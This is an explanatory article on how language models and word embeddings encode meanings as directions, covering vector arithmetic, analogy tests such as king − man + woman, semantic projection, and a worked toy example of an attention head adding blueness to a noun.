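# Directions in embedding space that encode meaning

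## Word vectors, directions and the layers of a transformer

A language model that processes the phrase "a blue creature" represents each word as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector for "creature" starts out the same in every text, but after some layers of computation it can encode that this creature is blue. Many researchers think that an attribute like blueness corresponds to a roughly fixed direction in the space of all such vectors. The model could then represent the creature as blue by adding a vector in that direction to the one it already has for "creature".

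The phrase shortens an example from *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, a lesson by Sanderson and Sun (2024) on the mathematics website 3Blue1Brown. They present the example as a made-up illustration of what the matrices inside a model could plausibly do.

### Vectors and directions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "blue" is usually a single token, while a rarer one may break into two or three. A typical vocabulary has 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, according to *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026), and the model stores a vector for each. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (3, 4), which can be pictured as an arrow that runs 3 steps across and 4 steps up from a fixed starting point. Two vectors add number by number, so (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2). The vectors in language models commonly have 768 to 8,192 numbers, or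 dimensions, and those in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, have 12,288. That is too many dimensions to picture, but the arithmetic is the same as in two.

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, so (3, 4) · (4, 3) = 12 + 12 = 24. It is positive when the vectors point in roughly the same direction, negative when they point in roughly opposite directions, and zero when they are perpendicular, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are. Singh (2024) points out in the university course slides *Natural Language Processing* that longer vectors also produce larger dot products. For example, (8, 6) has the same direction as (4, 3), but its dot product with (3, 4) is 48 instead of 24. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the dot product by both lengths. It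 is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 48 / (5 × 10) = 0.96 for (3, 4) and (8, 6). Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

What counts as a high cosine varies between models. Guha computed the cosine for all pairs of stored token vectors in dozens of open models. In many of them, mostly those with longer lists, the values cluster tightly around zero, except for obviously related pairs such as "cat" and "cats". In others, the average cosine is clearly positive, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. A cosine of 0.3 can therefore indicate that two words are related in one model but not in another.

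Projection measures how far a vector extends along a direction. If the direction has length 1, the projection is the dot product of the two; otherwise, it is the dot product divided by the direction's length. For example, the projection of (4, 3) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8.

Suppose a toy model uses three-number vectors and its blueness direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The table shows the result of adding one or two units of this direction to invented vectors for "creature" and "car".

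| Vector | Numbers | Projection onto blueness |
|---|---|---|
| creature | (2, −1, 5) | 0.4 |
| creature + 1 unit | (2.6, −0.2, 5) | 1.4 |
| creature + 2 units | (3.2, 0.6, 5) | 2.4 |
| car | (−1, 2, −3) | 1.0 |
| car + 2 units | (0.2, 3.6, −3) | 3.0 |

Each unit of blueness raises the projection by exactly 1 for both the creature and the car, although their vectors have little else in common. If b is a direction of length 1, adding α units of it to any vector v gives (v + αb) · b = v · b + α. Everything else the model encodes about the word is in v and contributes only the constant v · b. A direction can measure an attribute in the sense that the projection rises as the attribute gets stronger, whatever else the vector encodes.

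In the toy example, the plain car has a projection of 1.0 and the plain creature 0.4, so a projection of 1.2 could come from a very slightly blue car or a noticeably blue creature. Other attributes also change the projection unless their directions are perpendicular to blueness. Furriness along (0, 0, 1) would leave it unchanged, but furriness along (1, 0, 0) would raise it by 0.6 per unit, making a furry grey creature appear somewhat blue.

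No single number in the list stands for blueness here, and the same is true of real models, where an attribute is usually spread over many numbers and each number contributes to many attributes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect this in the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. A rotation changes the individual numbers in a set of vectors but preserves every length, dot product and cosine. If the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers were rotated, together with the matrices that act on them, the model would behave exactly as before, so nothing in the design ties a meaning to a particular number.

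### From token to prediction

A transformer first looks up each token of the text in its embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The token's row is called its token embedding, and it doesn't depend on context. In Sanderson and Sun's examples, "mole" gets the same row in all its senses, and "tower" gets the same row whether or not "Eiffel" comes before it. Some models add a second vector at this point to mark the token's position in the text, while others deal with position later.

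The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in a small version of GPT-3 and 96 in the largest (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. At any point, it equals the token embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The hidden state is the value of that total at one position after a given layer. Many people also call these vectors embeddings, but Elhage and colleagues avoid the word, partly because they think the vector at one position often carries information about other tokens.

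Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so if one layer adds a blueness vector at "creature", the vector stays there. A much later layer can still detect it, unless something in between cancels it by adding its negative. A layer detects directions by taking dot products with the hidden state, each of which measures how much of some direction the state contains. Guha describes the layer's weights as a collection of probes that take these dot products. A single probe may well mix several attributes, so one can't expect to find a weight for "blue" alone by inspection.

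Before each of these readings, the model rescales the vector in a step called layer norm. It subtracts the average of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation (the usual measure of their spread), then applies a learned scale and offset to each number. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the learned adjustment. The layers therefore respond to the direction of the residual stream and hardly to its length, so two units of blueness have less effect once the vector has grown long.

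Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. Several attention heads work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every token so far and adds to the current position a weighted mix of vectors computed from those tokens (the intermediate vectors are called queries, keys and values). Jurafsky and Martin point out that no other component takes information from other positions. So if the hidden state at "creature" has picked up the colour from the word "blue", some attention head must have moved it there. In models that predict text from left to right, a position also can't draw on later ones. The colour can therefore move from "blue" to "creature" in "a blue creature" but not in "the creature is blue", however many layers the model has.

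The feed-forward part of the layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times the length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. In the version Jurafsky and Martin present, the function sets negative numbers to zero. This lets the layer respond to combinations. For example, one entry of the longer list could stay at zero unless the hidden state contains enough of both "Eiffel" and "tower".

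After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with the hidden state at the last position is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the final hidden state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 1) for "roamed", (1, 0) for "slept" and (0, 1) for "the". The scores are 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

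Because a transformer is trained to predict the next token, the contents of the residual stream change from the early layers to the later ones. Jurafsky and Martin write that the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest layers. The phrase "the vector for 'creature'" is therefore imprecise, since in the highest layers the vector at that position mostly represents what comes after "creature".

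### Three spaces that share a name

People use "embedding space" for at least three things: the lookup table of token embeddings, the hidden states between layers, and the output space, where the unembedding vectors lie. In a standard transformer, all three have the same number of dimensions, so they are easy to mistake for a single space.

Elhage and colleagues give a simple argument against treating the lookup table and the output space as the same space. A transformer with all its layers removed multiplies each token embedding directly by the unembedding, so the best it can do is predict the next token from the current one alone. The embedding of "Barack" should then have a large dot product with the output vector of "Obama", but there is no reason for it to have one with the output vector of "Barack". The unembedding therefore does not undo the embedding, despite its name.

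*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared the embedding and output matrices in a version of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The cosine between a token's embedding and its output vector averaged 0.012, close to the 0 of perpendicular vectors. Part of that gap is a difference of coordinates, because the best rotation of one matrix onto the other raised the average to 0.44. An unrestricted linear map raised it to 0.574. The two spaces therefore share a good deal of structure, but even the best linear map between them is rough.

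Some models use a single matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, a practice called weight tying. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as the more common choice, but Lopardo and colleagues find that separate matrices now prevail among models with several billion parameters, such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models. Tying is now used mostly in smaller models, where it saves a lot of parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as examples. The shared matrix resembles an output matrix more than an embedding matrix, as Lopardo and colleagues found when they fitted linear maps between a tied OLMo-1B and the untied version. The tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied embedding matrix. They trace this difference to early training, when gradients from the output side are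 much stronger than those from the input side.

Hidden states in the middle layers may not use the same coordinates as either the embedding or the unembedding matrix. The popular logit lens technique applies the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state to see which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. This assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and Lopardo and colleagues note that they often do not. The later tuned lens technique fits a separate linear translation for each layer to correct for this.

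Another difficulty is that the cosine between two output vectors has no guaranteed meaning. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observe that a model's predictions depend only on dot products between final hidden states and output vectors. Doubling the first number of every output vector and halving the first number of every final hidden state leaves each dot product, and so each probability, unchanged, but it can change the cosines between output vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but after the doubling they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Both arrangements have the same loss on next-token prediction, so training gives no reason to prefer one set of cosines over the other. Park and colleagues also show that the same attribute has one direction among the output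 vectors and another among the final hidden states, and that the two coincide only after a suitable change of coordinates.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers often cite a result from one space to support a claim about another. The main mathematical results, including those of Park and colleagues, cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, for instance, layer 15 worked best both for reading attributes such as truthfulness from the hidden states and for changing those attributes by adding vectors. Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why the middle layers give the clearest directions.

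### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent features, which are properties of the input such as being blue, as directions in their vector spaces. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the name in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. The name does not always refer to the same claim, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family". A strong version covers every feature that a model uses, while a weak one covers only some. Versions also differ in what a direction has to do. One might require only that a researcher can read blueness off the hidden state at "creature" by projection. Another might require the model's later layers to rely on that direction when they predict what comes next, and they could easily not use a direction that a researcher can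 read.

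## Directions found by subtracting one word's vector from another's

The simplest way to find a direction for an attribute is to subtract the vectors of two words that differ mainly in that attribute. Subtracting "man" from "woman" cancels much of what the words have in common, such as referring to an adult human, and leaves a vector that roughly represents the change from male to female. If other words encode this change in the same way, adding the difference to "king" should give a vector close to "queen". People usually write this as king − man + woman ≈ queen.

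### The parallelogram rule

If the sum were exact, the four words would form a parallelogram, because the step from "man" to "woman" would have the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen". For any analogy "A is to B as C is to D", the parallelogram rule places D at B − A + C.

The rule is older than word vectors learned from text. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed it in 1973 as a model of human reasoning. They placed concepts in a space of a few dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which arranges items so that similar ones lie close together. Their model's answer to "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" was a concept near pig − rat + goat.

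Forty years later, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) applied the rule to vectors learned from billions of words of news. Their method became known as word2vec, after the software they released. Each word's vector is the same in every context, as with a transformer's token embeddings. In one version, called skip-gram, a very small network learns to predict the words up to ten places before and after a given word. In the other, the network learns to predict a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors. Neither version gets any information about analogies during training.

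They answered each analogy question in three steps:

1. Compute the vector B − A + C.
2. Rank all the words in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between their vectors and this result.
3. Remove A, B and C from the ranking and return the word at the top.

Suppose "man" is (4, 1, 0), "woman" is (4, 2, 0) and "king" is (1, 1, 5). Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (0, 1, 0), and adding that to "king" gives (1, 2, 5). The table compares five invented word vectors with this result and with "king".

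| Word | Vector | Cosine with (1, 2, 5) | Cosine with "king" |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1, 5) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| queen | (1, 3, 4) | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| prince | (2, 0, 5) | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| woman | (4, 2, 0) | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| man | (4, 1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The word closest to the result is "king", and "queen" is the answer only because the third step removes the words in the question. The difference vector still affects the answer, because without it the answer would be "prince", the nearest other word to "king".

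### Scores on analogy tests

Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Of these, 8,869 test semantic relations, such as a country's capital or currency, and 10,675 test syntactic relations, such as plurals and past tenses. An answer had to match the expected word exactly, so a synonym counted as a mistake. Their best skip-gram vectors got 65.6% right, compared with 24.6% for the best vectors from earlier neural networks. With a vocabulary of up to a million words, a random guess would almost never be correct.

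Given copper and its symbol Cu, the vectors correctly produced Zn for zinc, but for uranium they produced "plutonium", which is not a chemical symbol but a word that appears in similar texts.

A year later, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) raised the score to 75.0% with *GloVe*, a method they designed to produce linear directions of meaning. GloVe fits its vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other in the training text. The best version used 300 numbers per word and was trained on 42 billion tokens of web text. It answered 81.9% of the semantic questions and 69.3% of the syntactic ones correctly.

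The total depends heavily on which relations are in the test. Questions about capitals and US cities make up 38% of it, and pairs such as "boy" and "girl" less than 3%, by the counts in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016). Pennington and colleagues found that vectors trained on Wikipedia did better on the semantic questions than vectors trained on a larger collection of news. They thought this was probably because Wikipedia has thorough articles on most of the places in the test.

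In 2016, Gladkova and colleagues published a larger test called BATS, which also covers both word forms and meanings. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe's accuracy on BATS was below 30%, and conclude that whether one observes linear structure depends on the vectors, the test and the attribute. The directions found on the original test may still be real, but the 75% accuracy on that test was a poor estimate of how many relations have a direction.

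### How much the difference vector contributes

Linzen repeated the original test on word2vec vectors without excluding the question's own words from the possible answers. The nearest word to B − A + C was C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%, so the correct answer came first in at most 2%. In the king example, getting C would mean that moving from "king" along the gender direction gives a vector still closest to "king".

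The ranking formula shows how this can happen. If all word vectors have length 1, ranking a candidate D by its cosine with B − A + C is the same as ranking it by D · B − D · A + D · C. When A and B are similar words, such as "man" and "woman", the first two terms nearly cancel for most candidates, leaving D · C, the similarity between D and C. C itself scores highest on this term, so when C is excluded, its nearest neighbours have the advantage.

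Linzen accepts that the exclusion is defensible, since a person solving the analogy wouldn't answer "king" either, but points out that it makes the score weaker evidence about how the space is arranged. To see how much the difference vector contributed to the score, Linzen compared the usual method with simpler ones that leave it out. On one set of vectors, the usual method got 60% right, while returning the nearest neighbour of C, ignoring A and B, got about 24%. So on average the difference vector contributed a good deal.

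The average combines categories with very different results. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of C gave the right answer 70% of the time, because "bananas" lies close to "banana" whatever the direction between them. Even subtracting the difference vector instead of adding it gave the right plural 45% of the time. Success on plurals is therefore weak evidence for a plural direction. The simpler methods did poorly on superlatives such as "worst", so success there is better evidence for a superlative direction.

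Linzen also reversed the questions, and accuracy fell from 69% to 17% on US cities and from 90% to 53% on common capitals. If "Chicago is to Illinois" works because of a consistent difference, "Illinois is to Chicago" should work equally well, since it uses the same difference with the opposite sign. A direction from city to state can only be approximate, because two cities in the same state, such as Sacramento and Oakland, would need identical vectors for the step to be exactly the same. This problem doesn't arise for capitals, since each country in the test has only one.

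The result for excluded words also gives a rough idea of how parallel the differences are. Suppose that all word vectors have the same length and that the differences B − A and D − C both have length ℓ. The point B − A + C is then at distance ℓ from C and ℓ√(2 − 2c) from D, where c is the cosine between the two differences. D is nearer only if c is above 0.5, which means the differences are less than 60 degrees apart. Since C was nearly always nearer than the correct answer in Linzen's test, most pairs of differences were probably more than 60 degrees apart. Fournier and colleagues measured these angles in 2020 and found that differences for the same relation tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel. They are still more parallel than differences between randomly matched words, so a shared direction exists, but it makes up a modest part of each difference.

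Rogers, Drozd and Li raised a related objection in 2017. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2017 paper found that the expected answers tend to be predictable from how similar A, B and C are to one another, without using the relation itself.

### Analogies by people and language models

The same doubt applies to the rule as a theory of human reasoning. In 2020, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths collected thousands of human answers to open-ended analogy questions. The parallelogram rule predicted the most popular answers fairly well, but simple similarity, such as choosing a word close to C, better explained the full range. Liu, Griffiths and colleagues considered another explanation, that people may recognise good analogies but be bad at producing them, which would make their answers a poor test of the rule.

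Liu and colleagues therefore gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma-3-27B, and collected 40 answers per problem from each. They then had 390 people rate human and model answers on a seven-point scale for how well the relation between C and D matched the relation between A and B. The raters scored five of the six models higher than people, but only by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average. This difference came mostly from people's long tail of weak answers, and it largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers.

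They also used GloVe vectors to measure the cosine between B − A and D − C for each answer. Raters tended to prefer the models' answers where these formed better parallelograms than the human answers. Greater similarity between D and C did not increase this preference and, if anything, went with a smaller one. The parallelogram effect also held among only the most frequent answers, so people's weak answers do not fully explain it.

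Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram rule captures what people judge to be a good analogy, even if it does not describe how people or models come up with one. By average rank, similarity to C better predicted the answers people and models gave. But that average is sensitive to extreme misses, and the worst 1% of human answers account for half of the parallelogram rule's average rank. Among the top-ranked candidates, the parallelogram rule did better.

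These measurements come from GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 that none of the six models uses. A model's answers can form parallelograms in GloVe even if the model does no vector arithmetic internally. To test this, Liu and colleagues extracted hidden states from every fourth layer of the four open models. In GloVe, steps that were one standard deviation more parallel went with a rating 0.193 standard deviations higher. In the models' hidden states for single words, the figure was between 0.033 and 0.094, and it was even lower when the model read the word as part of the full analogy.

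They take this as a sign that the models don't rely on parallelograms in their hidden states to produce good answers. It is weaker evidence about directions in general, because the models may encode only some relations as directions. Lee and colleagues write that researchers have found directions in the last layer of Llama-2 for relations including gender, plurals and the link between country and capital.

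### Averages and attribute lines

The difference between two words' vectors contains everything that distinguishes the words. "Queen" differs from "king" in gender, but "queen" is also a rock band, a kind of bee and a chess piece with different moves. One can write each difference as g + e, where g is shared by all pairs with the same relation and e is specific to the pair. Averaging the differences of many pairs leaves g unchanged, while the e parts partly cancel. If the e parts are unrelated to one another and about equally long, the average of ten is about a third as long as a single one. Mikolov and colleagues gained about 10 percentage points of accuracy by averaging ten example pairs instead of using one.

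A direction can also be computed from two groups of words that are not paired. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, built a direction for size from "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other. They subtracted the vector of each word for small from the vector of each word for large and averaged the nine differences. Since every word appears in exactly three differences, this equals the average of the three "large" vectors minus the average of the three "small" ones. Subtracting one average from the other works for any two groups, even of different sizes. For example, a direction for blueness could be the average vector of many blue things minus the average vector of many things that are not blue.

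The nine differences did not agree closely. Across the attributes that Grand and colleagues studied, the cosine between one difference and the average of the other eight was 0.533, an angle of roughly 57 degrees. Part of that agreement comes from the method, because each difference shares a word with four of the others. Six unrelated words with perpendicular vectors of equal length would give a cosine of 0.43. Averaging is more important as a result, since the difference for any single pair of opposites could point some way from the average.

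Grand and colleagues then used these directions as scales. For example, they projected the GloVe vectors for animals onto the size direction and compared the resulting order with human ratings. This test avoids the main problems with analogies because it doesn't search for the nearest word or exclude any answers. It can also separate attributes that overall similarity would mix up, such as size and danger. Dolphins and alligators are fairly similar in size but differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

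They tested 52 combinations of a category and an attribute, such as animals by size, sports by danger and clothing by gender, and had 25 people rate the items in each. The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For a typical combination, the projections put 65% of pairs of items in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing.

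The results varied widely. First names by gender reached 0.94, but cities by cost scored −0.15 and professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors scored −0.12. The ratings were generally very consistent, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain most of these failures. The test cannot show whether GloVe encodes those attributes poorly for those categories or encodes them somewhere other than along the line between the chosen opposites.

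Subtraction was essential. When Grand and colleagues projected the items onto the average vector for the words at only one end of each scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. The vector for "large" also encodes that the word is an adjective, how common it is and what kinds of text it appears in. The vector for "small" encodes much of the same information, so subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

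The method also works with embeddings other than GloVe. The median correlation was 0.33 with word2vec vectors and 0.42 with vectors from BERT, an early transformer that represents words in context.

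## How an attention head adds a direction to a noun

A researcher can find a direction for blueness by subtracting word vectors. When a model processes "a blue creature", it needs to add that direction to the vector at "creature". An attention head has to do this, because only attention heads move information between positions.

Sanderson and Sun use the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest" to explain how an attention head can add a direction to a noun. They imagine a head that does nothing except update nouns with the adjectives in front of them. The vector at "creature" first represents creatures in general, then a fluffy blue one, and the vector at "forest" is updated with "verdant". They warn that real heads are much harder to interpret, because training adjusts their matrices in whatever way improves the model's predictions. However, the steps of the calculation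 are the same in every head.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) adapt the example to show why such a head would be useful. After "A scared, winged creature", the next word is probably a verb, and "fly" or "huddle" is far more likely than "debate". The model predicts that word from the vector at "creature", which at first encodes nothing about wings or fear. Adding the adjectives' meanings to that vector would reduce the prediction error, so training would tend to strengthen a head that did this.

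### Queries, keys and attention weights

Let xᵢ be the hidden state at position i. The head multiplies it by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K to get two much shorter vectors:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ  and  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ

Each number in the result is the dot product of xᵢ with one row of the matrix, so the rows are the directions along which the head measures xᵢ. In the made-up example, the queries that W_Q gives nouns point in nearly the same direction as the keys that W_K gives adjectives. The query at "creature" therefore has a large dot product with the keys at "fluffy" and "blue", and a small or negative one with the key at "A". Sanderson and Sun don't specify what W_Q does with words that aren't nouns.

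When the head updates position i, its score for position j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in each query and key. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, divide by √d because dot products tend to grow with d. If the entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so for d = 128 its typical size is about 11. A lead of 11 points would give one token about 60,000 times as much weight as another. The weights would then hardly respond to small changes in the scores, and the head would learn very slowly. After the division, the lead is about 1 and the ratio is below 3.

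A causal mask then sets sᵢⱼ to −∞ for every position j after i. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. Without the mask, the vector at "blue" could draw on "creature", the token the model has to predict there.

Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Since exp(−∞) is 0, later tokens get no weight. When Aᵢⱼ is large, most researchers say that position i attends to position j, so "creature" attends to "blue". Sanderson and Sun instead say that "blue" attends to "creature".

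A head that matched nouns with adjectives and ignored position would connect "creature" to every adjective earlier in the text. Queries and keys therefore need to reflect where a token is as well as what it is. Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each token embedding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, that position affects only the queries and keys in most current models. In these models, the head can favour nearby adjectives even though the residual stream contains no position vector.

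### Values and the addition

The attention weights determine which tokens the head reads. Two more matrices determine what it adds. The value matrix W_V compresses each hidden state into a short vector, the head averages these vectors using its attention weights, and the output matrix W_O expands the average to full length:

vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

hᵢ = W_O rᵢ

The model then adds hᵢ to xᵢ. If the head attends almost entirely to "blue", hᵢ is close to W_O W_V applied to the vector at "blue". The example works only if this product points in the blueness direction.

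Each head in a layer has its own four matrices, and the model adds each head's output to xᵢ. Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step as joining the heads' averages end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this gives the same result, because the large matrix splits into one block per head. Each head's contribution is therefore a separate vector that researchers can examine on its own.

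Beckmann and Queloz point out that a head can read other positions only as the earlier layers left them. In "a dark blue creature", the first layer reads "blue" before that position contains any information from "dark". One head could move "dark" to "blue" in the first layer, and another could then move the combined shade to "creature" in the second.

### A head with four coordinates

Suppose that each vector has four numbers, which measure whether the token is a noun, whether it is the word "blue", whether it is an adjective, and whether it refers to something coloured blue. The second and fourth differ because a creature can be blue without being the word "blue". The three tokens of "a blue creature" start as

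- a = (0, 0, 0, 0)
- blue = (0, 1, 1, 0)
- creature = (1, 0, 0, 0)

The head's query is 4 times the first coordinate, so only nouns have a nonzero query. Its key is the third coordinate, so only adjectives have a nonzero key. Queries and keys each have one entry here, so √d is 1. The value is the second coordinate, and W_O doubles it and writes the result into the fourth coordinate. The table shows how the head updates "creature", whose query is 4.

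| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Blueness added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 1 | 4 | 0.965 | 1 | 1.93 |
| creature | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on "blue" is exp(4) / (exp(4) + 2) = 54.6 / 56.6, or about 0.965. The head adds (0, 0, 0, 1.93), and the vector for "creature" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1.93). Its first coordinate still encodes that it is a noun, and its fourth now encodes that it is blue.

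In "a red creature", let "red" be (0, 0, 1, 0), an adjective other than "blue". The scores are again 0, 4 and 0, so "creature" attends to "red" as strongly as it did to "blue". But the value at "red" is 0, so the head adds nothing and "creature" stays at (1, 0, 0, 0). A high attention weight therefore doesn't by itself show that a head has added a colour to the noun.

The same head also adds blueness at positions that aren't nouns. "Blue" is not a noun, so its query is 0 and the head scores both "a" and "blue" at 0. Softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so "blue" gets half the weight and the head adds 1 unit of blueness there. If the next word is "roamed", with all four coordinates at 0, the head attends equally to four tokens and adds 0.5 units. A head can't give every token a weight of 0, because its weights always sum to 1. To add nothing at "roamed", it would have to attend to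 tokens whose values are close to zero, such as "a".

### The query-key and value-output circuits

Elhage and colleagues simplify these formulas by multiplying the matrices together in pairs. A score depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, and the output depends on W_V and W_O only through theirs:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d,  where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ,  where W_OV = W_O W_V

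The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The first product belongs to the query-key circuit, which determines how much each position attends to each earlier position. The second, the value-output matrix, belongs to the value-output circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. Real models still compute the short vectors because multiplying by the full products would be very slow.

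In the four-coordinate example, each product has one nonzero entry. W_QK has a 4 in row 1, column 3, so nouns attend to adjectives. W_OV has a 2 in row 4, column 2, so the word "blue" adds blueness. Changing that 2 to −2 would make the head remove blueness, while "creature" would still attend to "blue" with a weight of 0.965.

The two circuits also respond differently to changes in their inputs. If the attention weights stay fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input vectors, as *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) shows with diagrams. Doubling the second coordinate at "blue" would therefore double the blueness added to "creature". The attention weights, however, depend nonlinearly on those vectors. Doubling the third coordinate at "blue" would raise its score from 4 to 8 but its weight only from 0.965 to 0.999.

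### What one head can read and write

GPT-3 has 12,288 numbers in each hidden state but only 128 in each query, key and value. It has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in total. Sanderson and Sun calculate that a full matrix from hidden states to hidden states would have about 151 million entries, while the two narrow matrices W_V and W_O together have about 3.1 million. Including W_Q and W_K, each head has about 6.3 million parameters, and all the heads together have just under 58 billion, about a third of the model's parameters.

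Everything the head transfers from "blue" to "creature" has to fit into the 128 numbers of the narrow middle step. W_OV is a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, but its rank, the number of independent directions in its output, is at most 128. The head can therefore add vectors only within a subspace that has about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. The directions it can read are similarly restricted, so if two hidden states differ only in directions that W_V ignores, the head writes the same vector for both.

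Taylor argues that these small subspaces leave room for most heads in different layers to work without interfering with one another. But the 96 heads in a GPT-3 layer have 96 × 128 = 12,288 dimensions in total, as many as the whole residual stream. If most of them write a lot, some heads in the next layer will overlap with them. Heads in the same layer can also overlap. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that, in one layer, some heads' reading subspaces overlapped with that of the layer's main previous-token head about as much as random subspaces would, while others overlapped much less. Reading different subspaces may let the heads together extract more information than one could alone.

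Singular value decomposition separates a head's effect into simple parts. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of terms, each with a direction to read, a direction to write and a strength:

W_OV x = σ₁ (r₁ · x) w₁ + σ₂ (r₂ · x) w₂ + …

The head measures how much of the direction r₁ the vector x contains, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ₁, and writes the result along w₁. It does the same for every other pair and adds the results. All these directions have length 1, the read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. The number of terms with a non-zero singular value is the rank, so a GPT-3 head has at most 128 such terms. The four-coordinate head has one, with singular value 2, which reads the direction for the word "blue" and writes the direction for being coloured blue.

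*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this decomposition on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It calls the read directions the left singular vectors and the write directions the right ones. The two sides are swapped in Elhage and colleagues' notation because they write vectors as columns instead of rows. For language models, *Information Flow Routes* (2024) multiplied the write directions by the unembedding to list the tokens they promote, and found that some specialised heads promote tokens related to their topic.

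However, a pair of singular vectors may not correspond to a single attribute. Suppose a head reads the word "blue" and writes blueness with strength 2, and reads the word "red" and writes redness with strength 2, where the two read directions are perpendicular and so are the two write directions. The decomposition could return these two pairs. It could also return one pair that reads blue plus red and writes blueness plus redness, and another that reads blue minus red and writes blueness minus redness, because both versions add up to the same matrix. If the strengths differed, the decomposition would return the original two pairs. But it always makes the read directions perpendicular, and the model's directions for "blue" and "navy" probably are not, so they could not both appear in the list.

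### Word order under the causal mask

In "the creature is blue", the four-coordinate head adds no blueness at "creature" because the mask lets it attend only to "the" and "creature" there. Without the mask, it would attend to "blue" with a weight of 0.948 and add 1.90 units of blueness. French usually puts colour adjectives after the noun, so the mask has the same effect in "une créature bleue". The vector at "créature" is identical in every layer whether the next word is "bleue" or "rouge".

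The model can still connect the colour with the creature, but only at a later position. A head at "blue" could attend back to "creature", or a head at the next word could attend to both. A researcher who looks for blueness only at the noun would miss it.

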